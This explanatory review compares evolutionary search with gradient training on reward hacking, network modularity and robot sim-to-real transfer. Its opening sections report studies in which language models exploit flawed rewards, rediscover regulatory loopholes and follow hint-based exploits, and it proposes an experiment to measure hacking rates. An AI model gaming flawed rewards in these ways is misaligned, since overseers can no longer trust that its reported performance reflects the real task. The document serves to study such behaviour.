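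Ackermann and colleagues warn that their own method's preference for flat regions "could even cause reward hacking" if a flawed reward has flat but incorrect peaks. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no reward with such peaks, but the upright bonus looks like a candidate.

This is only a hypothesis, because neither experiment measured the breadth of its exploit. Both results also have simpler explanations. The standing robots may have been stuck in an ordinary local optimum, and the ES language models may have avoided nonsense because they always chose the most probable word. Qiu and colleagues also used noise with a σ less than a tenth of Milano and Nolfi's 0.02, so any preference for broad peaks should be far weaker in the language models.

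### Related tests from 2026

No one seems to have replicated the conciseness comparison. There also seems to be no study that trains language models' weights with both an ES and gradient-based reinforcement learning and compares how often the models cheat on coding tests, exploit learned reward models or become more broadly misaligned. A 2026 conference poster by Qiu and colleagues still lists a lower tendency to hack rewards among the advantages of ES, but the evidence is the same conciseness experiment. Their paper also suggests that ES-trained models are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. It cites Lehman and colleagues' humanoid experiments as support, but those measured tolerance of noise in the weights, not exploitation of a reward.

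In the closest comparison, evolution acts on text instead of weights. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. A language model read the rules and proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the results. One version trained the model's weights with reinforcement learning. Another kept the weights fixed and used a language model to mutate and combine the best strategies. Both could propose the same number of strategies.

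Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes, and the evolutionary search rediscovered 53.44%. Of the strategies reinforcement learning produced, 91% matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for the evolutionary search. But sampling many strategies from the original model found 53.75% of the loopholes, slightly more than the evolutionary search. The result is therefore better evidence that updating the weights helps than it is evidence about selection in general. On the first strategy each found, reinforcement learning and the evolutionary search scored almost the same, at 44.37% and 43.44%.

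In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, which has one language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for another and keeps the versions that score better. In one task, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. Both GEPA and reinforcement learning learned to exploit the flawed rewards. But in most of the GEPA runs, they explicitly asked for reward-hacking strategies, so the rates of reward hacking do not show which method is more prone to it.

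The evolved instructions made the exploit easier to see because they often described it in plain words. Deleting those words reduced the hacking and kept some of the useful improvements. An evolution strategy that changes weights produces no such text to read or edit.

Evolutionary search over computer code can also exploit flawed rewards. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people using AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs and selection keeps the better ones. One user's program created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. An automated critic warned users about common loopholes before each search began, but exploits still often appeared.

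### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive test would need several flawed rewards with exploits of known breadth. In coding, for example, a broad exploit might work through many different shortcuts in the tests, while a narrow one might require an exact string of characters. To measure breadth, researchers could first train one model to use each exploit and another to solve the task honestly, then add random noise to the weights of both and record how much each model's reward fell.

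They would then train the same starting model on each reward with four methods:

- An ES whose copies always choose the most probable word.
- An ES whose copies sample their words.
- GRPO with no KL penalty.
- GRPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty.

A gradient method that adds noise to the weights would be a useful fifth method, because it would show whether any advantage of ES comes from smoothing or from another part of the algorithm. All the methods should stop at the same level of the flawed reward, since otherwise one could look safer only because it had optimised less. Hidden tests would then measure whether the models had solved the task, and the averages would include every run.

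Such a test would need many more than four runs. Researchers would need about 60 runs of each method to detect a difference between hacking rates of 30% and 10%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Using small models would make that many runs practical.

If the breadth hypothesis is right, the ES should use narrow exploits less often than GRPO and broad ones more often, and both differences should shrink as σ decreases. If the conciseness result is explained by how each method chooses its words, the ES version that samples its words should hack the reward about as often as GRPO.

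## Does selection produce modular networks where gradient training does not?

Selection alone does not make networks modular. In the best-known experiments, evolved networks became modular when the task kept changing or when connections were penalised, and gradient descent can also produce modules with a similar penalty. In a separate comparison of networks that draw pictures, the evolved ones were organised much more neatly inside than the gradient-trained ones. But people had guided that evolution by eye, and the networks differed in several other ways.

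A modular network's units form groups, with many connections inside each group and few between groups. This kind of network should be easier to understand, because an engineer can study one group at a time, and easier to change without damaging the rest.

### Measuring modularity

The usual score, Q, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For a given division into groups,

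Q = Σ [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. The whole network has m connections, L of them inside a given group, and D is the number of connection ends at that group's nodes. If the ends were paired at random, a fraction of about (D/2m)² of all connections would fall inside the group.

Suppose six nodes form two triangles, and one more connection joins the triangles. The network has 7 connections and 14 ends. Each triangle has 3 connections inside it and 7 ends, so

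Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

If the two nodes that join the triangles swapped groups, Q would fall to −0.21. A network's score is the Q of its best division, which a program has to search for. With three connections between the triangles instead of one, the best division has a Q of only 0.17.

Q depends only on the wiring, and a network with few connections can score high by chance because it is easier to divide into groups. A high Q therefore does not prove that the groups do separate jobs.

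### Goals that keep changing

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small networks towards goals that either stayed fixed or changed over time. Each new goal combined the same sub-goals differently. For example, a network might first have to report whether an object appears on both sides of a small image, and later whether one appears on either side.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) summarise the results in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. Fixed goals usually led to non-modular networks. Even a network that started out modular soon evolved extra connections that raised its fitness but made it less modular. When the goals changed over time, networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules after each change.

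A small calculation shows why modules help. Suppose one unit outputs L = 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if not, and another unit outputs R in the same way for the right. The network answers yes if

L + R + b ≥ 0

With b = −1, the answer is yes only when both objects are present, and with b = 1, one object is enough. Changing b alone can therefore switch a modular network between goals, while a network that mixes left and right pixels throughout may need many changes at once. If the goal changes often, the modular network's descendants recover first.

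*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows the same effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model also suggests why changing goals can make evolution much faster, which was another finding from the simulations.

Changing goals do not always produce modularity, though. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks that had to keep switching between targets did not become more modular at any setting, even when only half of the target changed. Modules can also evolve without changing goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, they arose when a single gene network had to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while keeping its old pattern in others.

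### A cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a selection pressure that does not require the goal to change. Connections in a brain take material and energy, so evolution should favour brains with fewer and shorter ones. Biologists had suggested that modules might arise as a side effect.

The main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to detect whether both sides contained one. Its score was the share of all 256 possible images that it classified correctly. Clune and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations and ran 50 trials of each condition.

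In one condition, selection used only the score. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The score mattered more because the cost counted in selection only a quarter of the time. The table gives medians, except in the third row.

| Measure | Score alone | Score and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
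| Trials with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Selection for the score alone failed to produce modules because they gave no advantage in score. In a separate search, Clune and colleagues found perfect networks with many different combinations of connection cost and modularity. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so selecting for low connection cost as well as score favoured modular networks.

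They also tested several other explanations. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so a second objective alone was not the cause. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them produced neither sparser nor more modular networks. Counting connections instead of measuring their length worked about as well as the original cost.

Some of the rise in Q probably comes from sparse wiring. The cost also raised Q, though less than on the modular task, on a task that required combining information from all the pixels, where separate modules should be of little use. The separation of left and right inputs is stronger evidence of useful modules because it matches the structure of the problem.

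The adaptation results are also confounded, because the networks that evolved with a cost kept it while adapting to the new goal, and the others still had none. The difference between 3 and 65 generations could therefore come from the modular starting networks, the continuing cost, or both.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to hierarchy, in which modules combine into larger ones. Networks evolved with a connection cost became both modular and hierarchical, while those evolved without one did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy also helped networks adapt, even when the researchers controlled for modularity.

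### Clusters in gradient-trained networks

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for modules in networks trained by gradient descent, using a different measure called the normalised cut. This measure divides the total strength of the connections leaving each group by the total connection strength at each node, summed over the group's nodes, and then adds the results for all groups. For the two triangles joined by one connection, it is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. Lower values mean clearer groups.

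Any uneven set of weights will form clusters to some extent. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and checked whether the trained network was more clustered than its shuffled copies. They used 50 copies for most networks.

The results depended on the training method. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fully connected networks became more clustered than their shuffled copies when training included dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Penalizing large weights made the clusters clearer before pruning, which removes most of the weights, but no clearer than in the shuffled copies. A medium-sized network for colour photographs was usually no more clustered than its shuffled copies, except with certain combinations of dropout and pruning.

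Six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were each reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. This shows that training had arranged the weights non-randomly, but not that the networks nearly divided into separate parts. One of the six, Inception-V3, already had a modular design before training.

Filan and colleagues tested whether a task with separate parts produces separate groups of neurons by training networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should encourage it to process each half separately. Networks trained on the second version were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their normalised cut was no better.

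Training on many tasks can also produce groups of units that specialise in different kinds of processing, as Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues found in 2019 when they trained one recurrent network on 20 simple tasks from psychology and neuroscience. Specialised units can still have many connections to the rest of the network, so this is a different kind of modularity from the one Q measures.

Gradient descent can also produce modules when the loss rewards them. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that is low when a network is easy to divide. Training with this penalty on small digit images made networks more clustered, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, with little loss of accuracy. In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave every neuron a position in space and penalised each weight in proportion to the length of its connection. Their networks often developed visible modules.

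This is close to the cost that Clune and colleagues used. They cite a 1992 experiment in which a preference for short connections made a learning network more modular, but a later study failed to reproduce the effect with other learning algorithms. The details of training may therefore matter as well as the cost.

### The search method or the pressure?

These results suggest that modularity depends more on what the networks are optimized for than on the search method. Evolving networks for score alone did not produce modules on the retina task, and ordinary gradient training produced clusters only in some networks. Penalizing connections produced modules with both methods. But the studies used different tasks, network sizes and measures, so they cannot establish whether the same penalty has a stronger effect with one method than with the other.

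The biggest gap is that nobody seems to have published a clear replication of Kashtan and Alon's changing-goals result with gradient descent. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduces a project from the AI Safety Camp research programme on which factors lead to modularity in different kinds of learned systems. The project's members published a list of ten experiments they wanted others to run.

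One reason to expect a difference is that selection can favour networks that are easy to change, because those that adapt quickly after the goal changes leave more descendants. Gradient descent normally trains a single network, which has no competitors. It might still move towards weights close to good solutions for both goals, and those weights might be modular.

Testing this on the retina task would take little compute, because its networks have at most 129 weights and thresholds and there are only 256 images. Researchers could train the same network with a genetic algorithm and with gradient descent, using a fixed goal, changing goals or a connection cost, and calculate Q each time. The original networks had only integer weights, but Clune and colleagues got similar results with continuous weights, which gradient descent needs.

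### The Picbreeder comparison

Q depends only on how a network is wired. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compared what the neurons compute in evolved and gradient-trained networks with almost identical output.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and outputting its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. NEAT, which evolves both weights and connections, then produced the next 15. Users could publish their pictures for others to continue, and this eventually produced recognisable skulls, butterflies and apples.

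Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a randomly initialized network of the same size by SGD to draw the same skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

Because each network's input is a position in the picture, each hidden neuron's output across all positions can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued through the later ones, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The SGD network's neurons showed irregular, asymmetric patterns all the way to the output.

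The weight-sweep test looks at how these differences affect changes to the network. It works as follows:

1. Choose one weight and leave all the others alone.
2. Move it in steps above and below its trained value.
3. Redraw the picture at every step and see what changes.

Sweeping one weight in the Picbreeder skull network opened and closed the mouth, and sweeping another made an eye wink. In the apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeping weights in the SGD networks mostly distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry.

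A simpler function shows how two networks can give the same output but respond differently to a sweep. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Both of these formulas give the absolute value of x when k, a and b are all 1:

k [ (x)₊ + (−x)₊ ]

a (x)₊ + b (−x)₊

Changing k alters the slope on both sides and keeps the graph symmetrical, while changing a alters only the right side. The first formula represents the symmetry once and reuses it, which Kumar and colleagues call a unified factored representation. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation, in which a network handles the same regularity in several places and mixes up features that should be separate. They suggest that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

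Kumar and colleagues tested whether the SGD network has a neat structure spread across combinations of neurons. Principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation, made the patterns only slightly tidier. Sweeping random combinations of weights again distorted the SGD picture but changed the Picbreeder picture in meaningful ways. These checks make such a structure less likely, but they do not cover every way of transforming the neurons.

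Most of this evidence depends on people judging pictures by eye. Kumar and colleagues printed sweeps chosen to show both methods at their best, and also published all the others. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) made the test more systematic in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each non-zero weight in turn, used an AI model to check whether the picture still showed a skull, and scored the network by the share of changes after which it did. This score measures whether the object stays recognizable, but not whether the changes are meaningful, such as opening a mouth.

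### What else differed besides the search method?

The most important confound is that Picbreeder users had no fixed target, whereas SGD had to match the finished skull from the start. Users kept pictures that interested them, and people often like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared first, then a face, and only later a skull.

A 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley suggests that having a fixed target matters more than using evolution. They ran NEAT with a Picbreeder image as its fixed target and no people involved. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which hints at a fractured structure. Selection towards a fixed target therefore seems to have a similar problem to SGD. Picbreeder is closer to novelty search, since neither has a fixed target.

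The evolved network also grew over time. NEAT starts with a small network and occasionally adds a neuron or connection, so later features build on earlier ones. The SGD network had its full size from the start, with dense connections between layers, while the evolved network used only a few of them. When Kumar and colleagues trained the evolved wiring with SGD and no extra connections, all three runs got stuck before they could draw the skull.

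Do and colleagues had more success with wiring like this. They kept the Picbreeder network's connections but chose new starting weights and trained with the Adam optimizer. With the right settings, some neurons developed symmetric patterns. They also pruned an ordinary network by repeatedly removing neurons that behaved almost the same as others in their layer, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. Three standard pruning methods with the same number of remaining weights scored zero on the AI-judged test, while the new method scored above zero on all three Picbreeder pictures. So both the number of connections and their arrangement explain part of the difference. The score also fell when the network had more or fewer layers than the best number for that picture.

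The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Each target came from a Picbreeder network, so a small, well-organised network that draws it must exist. SGD had to train a network to copy a picture that suited another network. A fairer comparison would also include pictures produced by gradient-trained networks, or ordinary photographs.

Kumar and colleagues analysed only three of Picbreeder's thousands of pictures in depth. Huizinga and colleagues had earlier found well-separated features in many other Picbreeder networks, so these three are less likely to be rare exceptions. Their work does not show how a typical SGD network would compare across a random sample of pictures.

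Replacing the people in Picbreeder with AI models could help separate the effect of human taste from the rest of the process. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models looking at the pictures and choosing the parents. The models took smaller steps than people did, and their collection was less varied and evocative. The study aimed to recreate the conditions of the original experiment rather than the quality of its networks, so its picture collections do not show which part of Picbreeder produced the neat structure.

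### Do the neater networks learn better?

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem causally, noting that two networks can behave the same on ordinary data but differently when someone intervenes on them, for example by training them further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the Picbreeder networks forget less when gradient descent trains them on something new.

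Lehman and Stanley trained each network on only part of its picture. For example, they trained the skull network on just the area around the mouth, first to open the mouth in small steps and then to close it again. After repeating this 30 times, they measured the damage to the rest of the original picture. The Picbreeder networks did better than the SGD networks on all four changes that suited the Picbreeder networks' structure, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the best size, activation function and optimizer for the SGD networks.

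When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot, so the advantage depends on what the network has to learn. The four suitable changes came from weight sweeps of the Picbreeder networks, which could have made the test too easy for those networks. To check, Lehman and Stanley used an image editor to create a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The skull network still forgot less, although not all of the edited targets they tried worked equally well.

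Two further experiments suggest that the structure matters more than its evolutionary origin. Networks built by hand to represent symmetric functions, like the first formula above, also resisted forgetting when the target changed gradually. New networks trained to imitate the internal structure of a Picbreeder network forgot less than ordinary SGD networks, though more than the Picbreeder network.

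The experiment also resembles training with changing goals, since the target kept switching between two related pictures. The SGD networks did not become better organised, and their pictures steadily got worse. But training covered only part of each picture, so little in the training kept the rest intact. In the experiments with changing goals, evolved networks had to solve the whole task after every change.

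### Can gradient descent learn the neater structure by itself?

Imitation requires a well-organised network to copy. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to do without one. They train a second network to reconstruct the activity of the main network's neurons after squeezing it through a middle layer of only two or four units. The main network then minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

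where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this rewards regularity without specifying a particular pattern. The second network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns instead of putting pressure on the main network to change them.

On the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced more symmetric neurons than ordinary training did. It did not work with every random start, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only evolution can find such a structure.

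Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, an arithmetic task that small transformers often memorise long before they learn the general rule. With a standard penalty on large weights, a transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to solve at least 99% of unseen problems. Adding the best version of the new method reduced this to 8,000. In one version, a second network with fixed random weights reduced it to 33,000, so part of the benefit may come from limiting how varied the activity can be rather than from a learned model of regularity. The step counts leave out the extra computation for the second network.

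Much of this work comes from overlapping groups. Stanley helped create NEAT and Picbreeder and co-wrote the original comparison, the forgetting study and the compression study. Do and colleagues, who are at other institutions, provide more independent support for the claim that ordinary gradient training does not produce the orderly structure and that changes to training or wiring can partly recover it.

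It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the same skill. GPT-4 did not have this problem, but its correct answers don't show whether the mechanisms had merged. Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Researchers have found regular internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week in language models, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that did not change the prompts' meaning.

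## Do evolved controllers transfer better to real robots and new environments?

There is no good evidence that evolved controllers transfer better than gradient-trained ones. Both kinds can fail outside the simulator they were trained in, and the main remedy, varying the simulator during training, works with either method. Only one of the hardware studies below trained controllers for the same robot with both evolution and policy gradients, and it did not test the gradient method engineers use most.

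### Why a simulator's errors get rewarded

Testing a controller on a real robot is slow and wears out the parts, so researchers usually evolve controllers in simulation and copy the best one to the robot. The loss of performance when a controller moves from simulation to the robot is called the reality gap.

Every simulator overrates some controllers and underrates others. Evolution selects controllers by their simulated score, which is the real score plus the simulator's error, so the winners tend to have a large error in their favour. Suppose the real walking distances of 1,000 controllers have a standard deviation of 100 mm, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 200 mm. The winner in simulation would walk about 725 mm further than average in the simulator, but only about 145 mm further than average on the robot. The best controller on the robot would walk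 about 325 mm further than average.

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that any optimisation algorithm has this problem, because nothing stops it from exploiting a badly modelled effect that raises the score. Engineers usually know what their simulator gets wrong and avoid relying on it. Sims's twitching swimmers were an extreme case, but ordinary walking gaits can also exploit such errors.

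Mouret and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined its gait, and each gait was scored by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best evolved gait covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The real distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

With only two numbers to vary, they could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks. The real one seemed to have a single important peak, which overlapped only a small part of one simulated peak. Most of the error came from slipping feet and from fast, unstable gaits, in which small inaccuracies grow quickly. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, but evolution selected others that did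 better in simulation.

### Noise in the simulator

The oldest of the three main remedies is to add noise to the simulator, so that a controller cannot rely on events repeating exactly. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and light sensors, then used a genetic algorithm (GA) to evolve small recurrent networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.

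They evolved five networks for each task at each of three noise levels: no noise, the amount they had measured on the robot, and twice that amount. They then scored each network out of ten on the quality of its behaviour and on how closely the real robot matched the simulated one. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Simulator noise | Quality | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
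| Obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Lamp | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best match on both tasks. Without noise, one network evolved to turn by exactly ninety degrees every time, so in simulation it circled the room forever. The real robot never turned by exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this path and hit objects on its blind side.

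The other network had evolved with doubled noise and depended on it. It used the light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received enough light to register. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

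The marks are subjective and each average covers only five networks, so the examples are more convincing than the averages. Jakobi and colleagues also note that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

Jakobi later suggested adding noise specifically to the features that the simulator models badly, so that evolution cannot use them. Mouret and colleagues object that nobody has a general method for choosing which features need noise or how much. They consider the choice especially hard for legged robots.

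### Selecting for predicted transfer

Mouret and colleagues instead let evolution learn which simulated gaits to distrust. Their transferability approach selects for two things at once: the distance a gait covers in simulation and a prediction of how well the simulation matches reality for that gait. It works as follows:

1. A population of 40 controllers evolves in simulation for 200 generations.
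2. Every 20 generations, the robot tries out the controller that differs most from the rest.
3. The program measures how far the robot's path departed from the simulated path.
4. From these few tests, it predicts the mismatch for every other controller. It gives more weight to tests of gaits with a similar distance, body height and final heading in simulation.
5. At the end, it picks the fastest controller whose predicted match is above a set level.

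Predicting where the simulator fails can be much easier than predicting how a robot will move, which would require learning the physics. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on how high the body can rise would catch those cases.

With about ten tests on the real robot, this approach produced gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. They also went significantly further on the robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests. Another alternative used ten steps of stochastic gradient descent on the robot to improve the best simulated gait, but the result was still much worse than with the transferability approach. That approach did not find the best possible gait, which would have covered about 1,500 mm, because it avoids any behavior the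 simulator might model incorrectly.

### A store of gaits for a damaged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a six-legged robot for unforeseen damage. They first used MAP-Elites, the selection method that keeps the best solution in each cell of a grid of behaviours. The grid had six dimensions, one for the share of time each leg spends on the ground, with five levels per leg, giving 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, about 13,000 of them held a gait. This took about two weeks on one computer, but it only has to be done once for each robot design.

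When the robot slows down, it tries the stored gait with the best predicted speed, measures the real speed and corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one test, of gait y, the corrected prediction for another gait x is approximately

P(x) + k(x, y) × (measured speed of y − P(y))

where P is the speed in simulation and k is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot expected 0.40 metres per second and managed 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a predicted speed of 0.38 drops to 0.14. One with a similarity of 0.1 and a predicted speed of 0.30 drops only to 0.27, so the robot will probably try that kind next. It also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain, and it stops once a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

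The table compares the robot's median speed after adapting with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

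Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. Cully and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times in each condition, so this is strong evidence that the method works on hardware.

They compared it with other methods only in simulation, because months of tests would have worn out the robot. After 17 trials with a leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second, and picking stored gaits at random reached 0.21. A policy-gradient method reached 0.13 when it searched the stored gaits and 0.02 when it adjusted the 36 numbers that define a gait.

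This is weak evidence about gradient descent in general. The policy-gradient method needed 15 trials to estimate each step, so it took only one step in 17 trials. The version that scored 0.02 also did not use the 40 million simulated trials. After 150 trials, the method reached 0.23 with the stored gaits and 0.06 without them, so most of the advantage came from the stored gaits. The experiment tested an evolved collection of gaits with no neural network, so it does not show how evolved networks transfer.

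A robot can recover only if the store contains a suitable behavior. With a robotic arm, the same method reached its target in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage. For the other two, the right movements were not in the store, and the arm succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. The earlier *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combines a store of walking gaits with the transferability approach, so that the stored gaits are more likely to work on the real robot.

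*Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) describes a later method that did better than Cully and colleagues' on a physical six-legged robot. It learns a correction to the simulator, then searches for a controller in the corrected version. After losing a rear leg, the robot reached 0.21 metres per second by the eighth trial with this method, compared with 0.15 with the stored gaits. Each result comes from five runs. This method also searches without backpropagation, so a gradient baseline is still missing.

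### The gradient-based standard

Gradient-based reinforcement learning usually deals with the reality gap by domain randomisation, which extends the idea of a noisy simulator. Each training episode uses a simulator with different physical properties ξ, and the network learns to maximise its average reward over all of them:

J(θ) = E[ R(θ; ξ) ]

When friction varies between episodes, a controller that depends on one exact value scores badly in most of them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, for example, varied a robot's body mass between 75% and 150% of normal, its motor strength between 70% and 100%, and the delay before each command between zero and 0.05 seconds. However, a network that must cope with every version may perform less well in each of them, and the task is harder to learn.

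By 2025 and 2026, the standard way to train walking robots, including humanoids, was to use PPO on thousands of randomised simulations at once. Engineers often run the finished network on the real robot with no further training. Evolutionary methods have no comparable record on current robots. This difference reflects what engineers prefer and is not the result of testing the two methods under equal conditions.

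Either a gradient method or an evolution strategy (ES) can maximise the average in the formula, and Song and colleagues used ES to train one of their baselines.

### Two tests on real robots

The largest hardware test of neuroevolution had disappointing results. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine versions of neuroevolution, from a basic GA to CMA-ES and NEAT, using a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. The five missions included gathering in one place and making round trips between a food source and a nest. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, with 200,000 simulation runs for each controller.

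They also included two controls. One was Chocolate, which builds a controller from a ready-made set of six simple behaviours, such as moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them. In the other, the robots moved at random.

In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than random movement. The differences between the nine also disappeared, so the more advanced algorithms brought no benefit. All the methods had trained with sensor noise and random starting positions, but this did not prevent the drop.

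The randomly moving robots scored about the same in simulation and reality, so the simulator was not simply bad. Its main errors seem to have involved friction. Simulated robots slid past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the simulator and that Chocolate had less opportunity to do so because it had far fewer possible behaviours.

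The results show that evolution alone does not produce controllers that transfer well, but the experiments included no network trained by gradient descent, and one with the same freedom might also have failed. Chocolate's parts also contain human knowledge about what robots can reliably do, which may have helped as much as the smaller number of options.

Song and colleagues did compare evolution with a gradient method on a real robot, the four-legged Minitaur. They used meta-learning, which trains a network in simulation so that a little extra practice will adapt it to new conditions. The gradient version adapts by policy-gradient steps. In the evolutionary version, an ES trains the starting weights and the robot then adapts by hill-climbing:

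1. Make ten randomly altered copies of the current weights.
2. Run each copy once for three seconds.
3. Keep the best of the copies and the current weights.
4. Repeat the whole procedure five times.

The 50 runs take 150 seconds and test each new copy once. Testing each copy ten times would leave only five to try, and in noisy simulations, trying more copies generally produced a larger improvement.

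The first real test cut the battery voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts, far below the lowest value in training, and added 500 grams to one side of the robot. The second replaced its rubber feet with slippery tennis balls. The evolved policy improved in both, and its reward doubled in the first. The gradient version started from a similar level and also had 50 runs, split into two steps of 25. It did not improve in the first test and got worse in the second.

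Song and colleagues blame noisy gradient estimates, which is plausible because falls and slips make the same walking policy score very differently from run to run. But they compared two ways of adapting, and one of them used only two gradient steps. They also found that the adapted policy beat one trained by domain randomisation, but the domain-randomised policy was trained with an ES too, and it had no practice on the robot.

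In simulation, they trained a domain-randomised policy with policy gradients, and it did better than the gradient-based meta-learning policy even after that policy had adapted. They report no test of this stronger baseline on the real robot, so the experiment does not show whether evolution would have beaten the standard approach.

### Learning when luck affects the score

A controller is more likely to work in new conditions if it has trained in varied ones. But variation also makes scores depend partly on luck, because one copy of the controller may get an easy start and another a hard one. Milano and Nolfi found that PPO handles this better than the OpenAI ES.

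Milano and Nolfi ran each method ten times on Slime Volley, a simple volleyball game against an opponent with fixed skills. The ball starts each episode with a random speed and direction. Controllers rarely hit it early in training, so their early scores depend mostly on whose side it flies towards. PPO quickly learned to play well, but the ES failed.

They then balanced the launches by making every second episode repeat the previous launch in the opposite direction, so both players received the same balls. The ES now learned to play, even though the range of launches was as wide as before, so its network was large enough despite being smaller than PPO's.

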